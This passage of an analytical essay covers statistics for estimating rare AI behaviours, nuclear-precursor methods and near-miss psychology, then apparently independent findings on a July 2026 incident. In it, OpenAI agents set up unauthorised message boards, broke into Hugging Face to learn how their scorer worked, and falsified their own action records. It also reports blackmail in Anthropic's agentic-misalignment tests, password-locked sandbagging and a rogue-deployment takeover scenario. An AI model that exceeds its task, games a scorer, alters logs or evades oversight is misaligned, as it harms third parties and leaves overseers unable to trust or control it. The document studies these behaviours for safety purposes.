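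The estimate can also miss rare behaviours entirely. If no kind appears exactly once, it gives a missing mass of zero, yet a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 transcripts. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that Mossel and Ohannessian proved that, without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, no method can guarantee a small relative error in estimating the missing mass, even with ever more data.

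### When a test finds nothing

The *rule of three* applies when testers have a particular behaviour in mind and never see it. If the behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 300 runs without the behaviour, a tester can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of runs. If people use the system a million times, a rate just under 1% would produce almost 10,000 cases. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need three million runs without the behaviour.

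The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives a single best guess instead. It assumes that, before any runs, all rates are equally likely, and after n clean runs it puts the chance of the behaviour in the next run at 1/(n + 2). After 300 runs that is 0.33%, or 3,300 cases in a million. But few people would think an AI system is as likely to threaten its users 90% of the time as 1% of the time, so this assumption is usually too pessimistic for shocking behaviour.

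Testers rarely look for just one behaviour. If they look for 20 and see none of them in 300 runs, they can be 95% confident that all 20 have rates below about 2% per run, compared with about 1% if they had looked for only one.

### Where both estimates break down

Both calculations require every run to be an independent draw from the same source, and AI tests often violate this requirement. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) includes the requirement in its definition of the missing mass.

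Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each. If the behaviour depends entirely on the task, the tester has effectively made only ten observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. She would learn more from running 300 different tasks once each.

Groups of agents make it hard to decide what counts as one observation. When agents within a run copy one another, the tester should count whole runs rather than messages. In Emergence World 2, agents in one world repeated the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times. Counting messages would make the phrase look very common and suggest that little new slang was left to discover. Now suppose each of the eight worlds had developed one favourite phrase of its own. Counting by world, each phrase would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate for a new phrase in the next world would be 8/8, or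 100%.

A new model is a different source, so results from the old one do not carry over automatically. The same is true if the developer gives the old model new tools, puts it in a larger group or connects it to real accounts. Past results may still be useful as a starting point, but the tester has to argue that the systems are similar, which the formulas cannot show.

Attackers also violate the assumption, because they search for the prompts most likely to cause trouble. An attacker may be able to produce a behaviour every day that ordinary users trigger once in ten million conversations.

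### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from each run by measuring how close a system came to an unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by estimating each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000, a single test will almost always produce a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 0.1%.

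A few unusually effective prompts often account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore look at Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. As n grows, Q(n) tends to follow the curve

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten most effective prompts in the test.

For example, suppose the best prompt in a hundred works once in 10,000 tries, and the best in a thousand works once in 1,000 tries. The left-hand side of the equation has fallen by a quarter, and the curve implies that it will fall by a quarter of its current value with every further tenfold increase in n. The forecast success rate is about 0.6% for the best prompt in 10,000, 2% for the best in 100,000 and 5% for the best in a million.

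Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 prompts and used a small set to forecast how effective the most effective prompt in a much larger set would be. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but misses other answers that would be just as harmful.

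When 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the most effective ones, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely reassure developers.

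In a smaller experiment with a more realistic measure, the researchers sampled many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word from the instructions. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time that it would exceed one half.

The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave the model multiple-choice questions on whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test set had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, the method's forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared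 with 18 for the simpler method. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in freer situations.

Small risks can also add up when no single prompt is very likely to cause a failure. If each of a million prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of causing one, at least one failure is practically certain.

These results are good evidence that testers can predict some rare behaviour. But the largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and Jones and colleagues checked them against prompts from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt or users who bring new kinds of task. The method also requires a way to recognise the behaviour, so someone has to specify it first. It could not have predicted emergent misalignment unless a tester had already thought to look for it.

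### Tests that understate ability and tests that overstate propensity

Forecasts based on elicitation probabilities describe a system under the conditions of the test, which may not bring out the system's best performance. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers get and the best that someone else could achieve.

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts with a simple harness. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success. After release, someone writes a better harness that raises the success rate to 10% and lets the model make 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%, although the model has not changed.

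The gap also limits how reassured a developer should be when a test doesn't find a dangerous ability. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and a quick test would reveal it 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 15%. Finding nothing in a thorough test that would reveal the ability 95% of the time lowers the probability to about 1%.

Testers cannot easily judge how thorough a test was, because they do not know what it missed. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full performance without it. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. This is encouraging for testers who can fine-tune a model and already know what good answers look like,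 but less so for abilities beyond the testers' own, because they could not write the examples.

Strong elicitation creates the opposite problem for propensities. Jones and colleagues note that optimising prompts to find a behaviour can turn up instances too rare to occur in practice. The probability that a system misbehaves in ordinary use is the chance that a triggering situation arises multiplied by the chance that the system misbehaves in it, and a contrived test measures only the second of these.

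Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models that managed a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic said that it had seen no such behaviour in real use, and that the scenario deliberately left the model few other options. If one job in a million resembled this scenario, a 96% rate would produce about one blackmail attempt per million jobs.

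A contrived scenario can also make a model seem safer than it is, if the model behaves better when the scenario looks artificial. In another version of the experiment, the researchers first asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The experiment is strong evidence that the model could produce blackmail without being told to, but poor evidence of how often it would do so at work, since the real rate could be higher or lower.

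### Measuring how close an accident came

Serious accidents are usually too rare for a count of them to give a good estimate of risk, so some industries study the events that could have led to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this systematically since shortly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

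Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. Analysts take a computer model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core. They mark the equipment that really failed as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For an event such as an emergency shutdown, the result is the *conditional core damage probability*,

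P(core damage | what happened).

If equipment was out of order for a time, the analysts instead calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. They normally class an event as a *precursor* if the figure is at least one in a million, and as a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in a thousand. In recent years, about 100 to 200 reports a year have received a complete first review, which eliminates about 85% of them.

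| Event | What happened | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency cooling | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments misled the operators, and a steam generator boiled dry | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspections found a damaged reactor vessel head, along with other faults | 0.6% |

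None of these events damaged a reactor core. But in March 1979, eighteen months after the first Davis-Besse event, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread what was happening, and the core partly melted. The programme did not yet exist, so no one at the NRC had calculated the 0.1%. Even if someone had, a low figure for one event would not have ruled out an accident, because similar events could happen at many plants.

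Adding up the probabilities gives a rough check on them. The NRC lists 28 significant precursors between June 1973 and January 1979. Their probabilities total about 0.9, so one would expect about one accident from events like these, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. The probabilities of the 21 significant precursors from May 1979 to 2002 total only about 0.1, and none of those events led to core damage. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because a single accident is consistent with many totals and the analysts who studied the early events already knew about it. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco also account for most of the early total.

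Someone assessing an AI episode could ask the same question. Suppose agents get out of a test environment but do no damage. An automated monitor might have caught 90% of attempts to do harm, staff might have caught 80% of those the monitor missed, and the security of outside computers might have stopped 95% of the rest. The probability of serious harm given the escape is then

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001,

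which would just qualify as a significant precursor by the NRC's standard. If the staff rely on the same monitor to tell them when to look, they add no protection, and the probability is five times higher.

Nuclear analysts have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they understand how a core melts. AI developers have much shorter records of how their safeguards perform, and nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause a disaster. The final estimate would often be little more than a guess, but working it out would make the assessor name the safeguards that remained and ask whether one fault could disable several of them.

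### Why near-misses reassure people

People often draw the wrong lesson from an accident that nearly happened. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only by luck, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both very differently from the one whose mission failed.

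Further experiments tested whether near-misses also make people take more risks. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described one in a 2011 article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a severe storm was very likely. Such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of these participants chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

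The earlier storms should have reassured people a little. If the 40% estimate rested on ten storms, four of which had wrecked the wheels, three more safe drives would lower it to 4/13, or 31%. But Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of Bayesian updating and concluded instead that people felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

People may take more or fewer risks after a near-miss, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did. A family whose house survives a mudslide might conclude that the house is safe. If they notice that the mud missed it only because some trees happened to be in the way, they are more likely to take precautions. Similarly, staff at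 an AI company might be reassured that escaped agents did no harm. They would learn more by asking whether a safeguard stopped the agents or whether the agents had no harmful task to pursue.

The same complacency appears outside laboratories. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites research finding that, after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents who had suffered little damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too.

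Near-misses can also lead people to overestimate risk. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near-misses, but this does not mean that most near-misses lead to disasters. The NRC lists 49 significant precursors between 1973 and 2002, a period in which American commercial reactors had one core-damage accident. Anyone who studies only disasters and looks back for warnings will find them, but will not see how often similar warnings were followed by no disaster.

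### When a small probability justifies action

A precaution can be worth taking even when the danger probably isn't real. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $50 million. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than 2%, because the expected loss from doing nothing is then more than $1 million. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so it is right to take the precaution even though there is a 95% chance that nothing would go wrong without it.

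More generally, if the precaution costs C and prevents a fraction e of a loss L, the threshold is

p = C / (e · L).

A precaution that works only 40% of the time has a threshold of 5% instead of 2%. C should include everything the precaution sacrifices, such as the benefits users lose when a developer delays a release.

An unexpected episode changes the right decision only if it moves the probability of a new capability across the threshold for taking precautions. The tester whose agents broke into an administrator's account put that probability at 32% after one break-in. Suppose the precaution is to restrict the agents' network access for a week, and a capable group left unrestricted would certainly cause a loss of 50 units. She should then act at once, even though a fault in the test is the more probable explanation. But her estimate before the break-in was 5%, already above the 2% threshold,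 so she should have restricted access from the start.

Expensive precautions have higher thresholds, and a cheap investigation may then be the best response. Suppose the precaution costs 10, the loss is still 50 and the probability is 5%. The threshold is 20%, so acting immediately is not worthwhile, and doing nothing costs 2.5 on average. If a test that costs 0.5 would settle the question, the developer can run it and take the precaution only if the danger is real. The average cost falls to

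0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.

This is a good argument for repairing the environment and running the agents again before either dismissing an episode or abandoning a project.

### False alarms and repeated warnings

Acting on small probabilities will produce many false alarms. At a probability of 5%, 95 out of 100 precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. With the original numbers, the precautions are still worthwhile, because all 100 together cost 100 units and prevent losses of 250 units. Counting only the false alarms is the same mistake as regretting fire insurance because the house did not burn down.

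The calculation omits the effect of false alarms on the people who receive them. Staff who have stopped work for nothing several times may ignore the next warning, even if it is about something much worse. If lost trust adds 0.5 to the loss from each false alarm, the threshold in the original example rises from 2% to about 3%. LSE's collection of essays on close calls (2010) also raises the dangers of reacting to every weak signal. An organisation that investigates every signal may not have time to do it well.

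Repeated false alarms are also evidence about the danger. If 40 similar warnings have all come to nothing, the upper limit for the share that are genuine is about 7%. That is still well above a threshold of 2%, so the critic cannot yet say that the warnings can be ignored. It would take about 150 false alarms in a row to bring the upper limit down to 2%. Someone who claimed that one warning in ten was genuine should give up that figure much sooner, because if that figure were right, 40 false alarms in a row would have a probability of only 1.5%. These calculations assume that the warnings concern similar systems. A long run of false alarms about less capable models is much weaker evidence about a more capable one.

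The argument becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If a disaster would do a million times as much harm as the precaution, the threshold for acting is a probability of one in a million, and almost any frightening story seems to meet it. Nobody can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million by judgement alone, and someone could invent an equally unlikely disaster that the precaution would cause. It is more reasonable to demand evidence that sets the feared outcome apart from countless other imaginable ones, such as a measured elicitation probability or a chain of safeguards that has already partly failed.

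### Rules on unforeseen capabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats unforeseen capabilities as an unsolved problem. It notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, it reports, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The threshold calculation partly resolves this dilemma, because the amount of proof a rule needs depends on how burdensome the rule is.

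The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, asks for open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. It also asks developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for instance with suitable tools and further training. These provisions address the right problems but set no numerical standard for how much open-ended testing is enough. Testers could judge whether further testing is likely to find something new by counting the kinds of behaviour they have seen only once.

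Both the AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, require developers to report certain incidents. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. The Californian definition is mostly similar, but it includes one kind of near-miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, which sensibly keeps deliberately induced behaviour out of the record.

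Neither law has an equivalent of the NRC's threshold, under which an event can count as a precursor if it had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to disaster. If agents escaped from a test environment and happened to do no harm, their developer might have no duty under these definitions to report the escape. Regulators would then learn about such events mainly from companies that chose to disclose them, so they could not tell whether a year with few reports had been safe.

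## A full assessment: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study its records, whereas most episodes reach the public through a company's announcement or a handful of excerpts. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which also studies the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the week from 7 to 13 July and answers seven questions that the researchers had agreed with OpenAI.

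### What the investigators found

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a piece of software with a specific security flaw. To pass, the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

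About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that nobody could complete. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's programs are, unintentionally, impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into finding a way to deceive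 the scorer.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 11 and 12 July they got into the company's production systems and reached private databases and repositories. Some agents also falsified parts of their own action records, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

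Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the attack had already slowed, partly because so many agents had stopped and partly because it had turned up nothing to help the agents deceive the scorer. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

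### How far to trust the record

The break-in at Hugging Face is beyond reasonable doubt because the company has its own evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The only evidence of what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned comes from records that OpenAI supplied.

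The part of the service that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Wijk and colleagues were careful not to count each of these as a message, because most were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. They identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.

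During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. To test how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors in it. They found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and the likely author of six more. Finding 99 of the 100 authors gives 95% confidence that the set includes the authors of at least about 95% of all the messages.

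The investigators discovered only on this last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have missed one of their report's most important findings.

The investigators had six days on site in total, and most of the transcripts were far too long to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

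Wijk and colleagues worry in particular about two biases that the AI analysts may have introduced into the report. The analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its deceptions look more innocent than they were. They may also have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The message counts and the order of events are less vulnerable to these biases.

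OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, although they stand by their claims.

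### Who was surprised?

Shortly after the report came out, Cotra published a list of five things that she had been very wrong about when the investigation began.

| Subject | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had broken out separately, or one agent had started several helpers | About 1,200 separate agents had found one another |
| Messages | Reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled, or agents had sometimes come across each other's files | Agents had used several message boards |
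| Goal | The agents wanted to steal the answers | They could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn about the scorer |
| Helping others | Not stated | Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group |
| Records | Not stated, but she had not seen sophisticated attempts at a cover-up before | Agents put great effort into altering the records of their actions |

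Cotra has studied AI risk for years, so her surprise carries some weight. But she wrote the list from memory after the investigation, rather than recording her expectations beforehand. Her third assumption came from OpenAI's initial public account that its agents broke in to steal solutions. This assumption was also less wrong than the list suggests. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the AI analysts judged that about 60 focused mainly on the scorer and about 30 focused mainly on solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.

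The messages may have surprised people at OpenAI much less. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues report that several researchers there told them these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators also saw a transcript from 26 June in which an agent came across a bulletin board that other agents had made.

The footnote gives the date the behaviour began, but not the date anyone at OpenAI noticed it. If the researchers saw the boards in May, they had reason to expect more, and the July board was a predictable result of giving the same models a similar opportunity. If they found the earlier boards only while searching old logs in July, agents had been communicating for weeks without anyone noticing, which is a serious failure of monitoring.

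Either way, Cotra's surprise about the messages is poor evidence that the models had suddenly gained a new ability. It mostly reflects what OpenAI had not yet told outsiders. The scale of the cooperation is more likely to have been a real surprise. Someone who knew about the boards in May could have predicted another board without predicting that 700 agents would use it to attack another company.

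### Was the benchmark to blame?

Nobody told the agents to carry out the attack. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and any other approach would count as failure. But much else about the experiment made the attack more likely. The agents had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and some had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. One researcher said the company had also trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why these agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board.

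Shortly before the attack, OpenAI had unintentionally run something like a repair test. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused the shared service to fail, and a security investigation began the next day. The company paused some evaluations, dealt with a weakness that had given agents administrator access, and on 6 July moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased all the old messages. The new runs started on the evening of 7 July, and agents were leaving messages again by the following afternoon. That night another agent, unaware of the existing board, started what became the main one.

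The agents therefore did not depend on messages left over from June. They invented a way to communicate at least twice in the new runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But they could still leave messages after the repair, so the new runs do not show that they would have found a way around proper isolation.

More than one model showed the behaviour. The final set of transcripts includes 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol agents. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched with each model, so outsiders cannot tell which model was more likely to take part.

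The most useful experiment not yet run would give the same agents only tasks they can complete. If they stopped looking for other agents, the impossible tasks would explain most of what happened. Another version could truthfully tell the agents how the scorer works, which would remove their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. The investigators could run neither experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it.

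### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They had no single-agent baseline to measure this against, so it is a judgement, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

The clearest case is what the agents learned about the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it can't see how the work is scored. Agents close to the end of their budgets used the board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped. Most attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A lone agent could not have learned this way, however large its budget, but the group could because the board kept information after individual agents had stopped.

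It is harder to tell how much the group contributed to the break-in. One agent found the first way in, and a different agent made the main advance later that day. With hundreds of agents at work, one might well have made such a discovery without help. But these agents had something to build on. The first was responding to a request that another agent had posted, and hundreds of others joined after it shared its result. Sharing partial results probably made the attack much faster, but measuring how much faster would require a run without the board.

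There is good evidence that the messages affected what agents did. One agent considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The investigators also traced many assignments from the agents that sent them to the agents that carried them out. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine (30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 49%) had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

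Other examples look less like an efficient organisation. An agent with a risky proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents repeatedly mispredicted when their computing environments would restart. The group never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the week the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

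### What the agents can do and what they tend to do

One successful attack is enough to prove that agents running on these models can break into a real company's systems when they have enough time and can share their results. Nobody knows how reliably they could do it again, because the attack was a single event, however many agents took part.

The evidence about the agents' propensities is also striking, but it applies to narrower conditions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent justified going ahead by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused because it judged the activity malicious.

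A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did so. If the agents were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate of reporting below about 0.2%. But nearly all ran on the same model and read the same messages, so they amount to far fewer than 1,300 independent observations.

The 90% figure also leaves out most of the agents that OpenAI launched. If there were at least 20,000 of them, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. The board mainly attracted agents that were already looking for a way to cheat, and they found others there doing the same. Nearly all the agents in that position were willing to join. An agent that books someone's travel is in a very different position, and these percentages are little evidence of what it would do.

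The agents showed little sign of wanting to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. In their searches, the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step.

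Those searches may have missed a good deal. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them missed a case the investigators already knew about. These failures support the claim that the agents have other abilities or habits that nobody has seen.

### A warning shot or a failure of governance?

Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot, perhaps the last one people will get. Compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, she feels it is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test so it would pass, or look at an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted individual agents.

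In her argument, agents first set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning that they keep running inside an AI company without its permission. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of future systems. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those systems too.

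The incident gives some support to the first step. The agents kept their board going for days, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. The incident gives much less support to the later steps. Cotra herself says these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy, and thinks they could easily have done more if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. She may be right, but nobody has tested that situation.

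Cotra's figure of 50% isn't based on a defined scale, so no observation could show that the right figure was 20%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a better way to see how much the argument depends on each. If there are five steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is about 8%. At 30% per step, it is about 0.2%. Cotra has also made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. She wrote that frontier agents will probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

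The comparison with earlier cheating is also limited because the setting changed along with the models. The earlier cases that Cotra describes involved single agents. Older models might have done something similar if someone had given tens of thousands of them impossible tasks, several days and a way to leave messages. Without a test of older models in the same setting, the incident is only modest evidence that newer models are more inclined to conspire.

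Security analysts have instead read the incident as mainly a failure of governance, and there is plenty of evidence for this in the record. OpenAI wanted to isolate the agents but let them share a service where they could leave messages. It gave them a benchmark full of broken tasks and switched off the cyber filters, which the investigators think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It restarted the experiments two days after opening a security investigation, and then took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked another company.

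Weak isolation explains how the agents got the opportunity, but not why nearly all the agents on the board took it. The governance reading is most persuasive about the remedy. Better isolation would probably have prevented this incident whatever the agents were inclined to do, and it is a small burden compared with the possible harm, so it is justified on either reading.

It is less persuasive as a reason to stop worrying about the models. Companies regularly make mistakes with isolation, and they are giving agents more access to real systems, so what an agent does when a safeguard fails will still matter. OpenAI treats the two readings as compatible. In its report, it also calls the incident a warning shot and lists the agents' cheating and their persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes.

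The incident did real harm and came close to doing worse. That it did not is little comfort, because most of the agents shut down for a reason the investigators could not discover, and no known safeguard stopped them.

### A civilization of agents?

The agents' messages can read like messages between people. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board and announced that it had found others. Agents addressed each other by name, exchanged thanks and apologies, and pressed each other to keep promises. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have argued over whether it is right to call such agents civilizations.

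The record supports some of what the word suggests. The agents developed rules for putting a plan on hold or vetoing it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. A later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted their predecessors' practice of signing messages. Passing customs on to newcomers is part of what people mean by a culture.

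But the agents were mostly copies of one model. They often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense to anyone else, perhaps because they shared training and had similar tasks. When a thousand people cooperate, they have to overcome differences in language, knowledge and interests. Copies of one model start with few such differences, so their cooperation is less of an achievement.

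The word "altruism" raises a similar problem. Cotra uses it for agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that called such an act altruistic. But many of these agents had already seen the flag for their task and assumed that the scorer would fail them for it, so they expected to lose little by helping. One reasoned that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero" and that a sacrifice was therefore rational.

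The word fits other cases better. Agents regularly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed hardly any agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. But of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the AI analysts counted only 21 whose reasoning mentioned helping others or strengthening the group, while 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

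A plainer description is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test, and that cooperating and hiding things became useful for doing so. This explains most of the record, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents helped others without benefiting themselves. One could decide between the descriptions by comparing their predictions. If the agents have a general inclination to help other agents, they should do so even when their own task is easy and the others are strangers running on a different company's model. If they only want to pass, they should ignore the board once they have finished. Calling them a civilization predicts neither result.

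### Evidence from other incidents

Incidents at other companies make it less likely that OpenAI's experience was a one-off. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Decoder reports that the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment, faking results or trying to cover their tracks. Wijk and colleagues add that there are also reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

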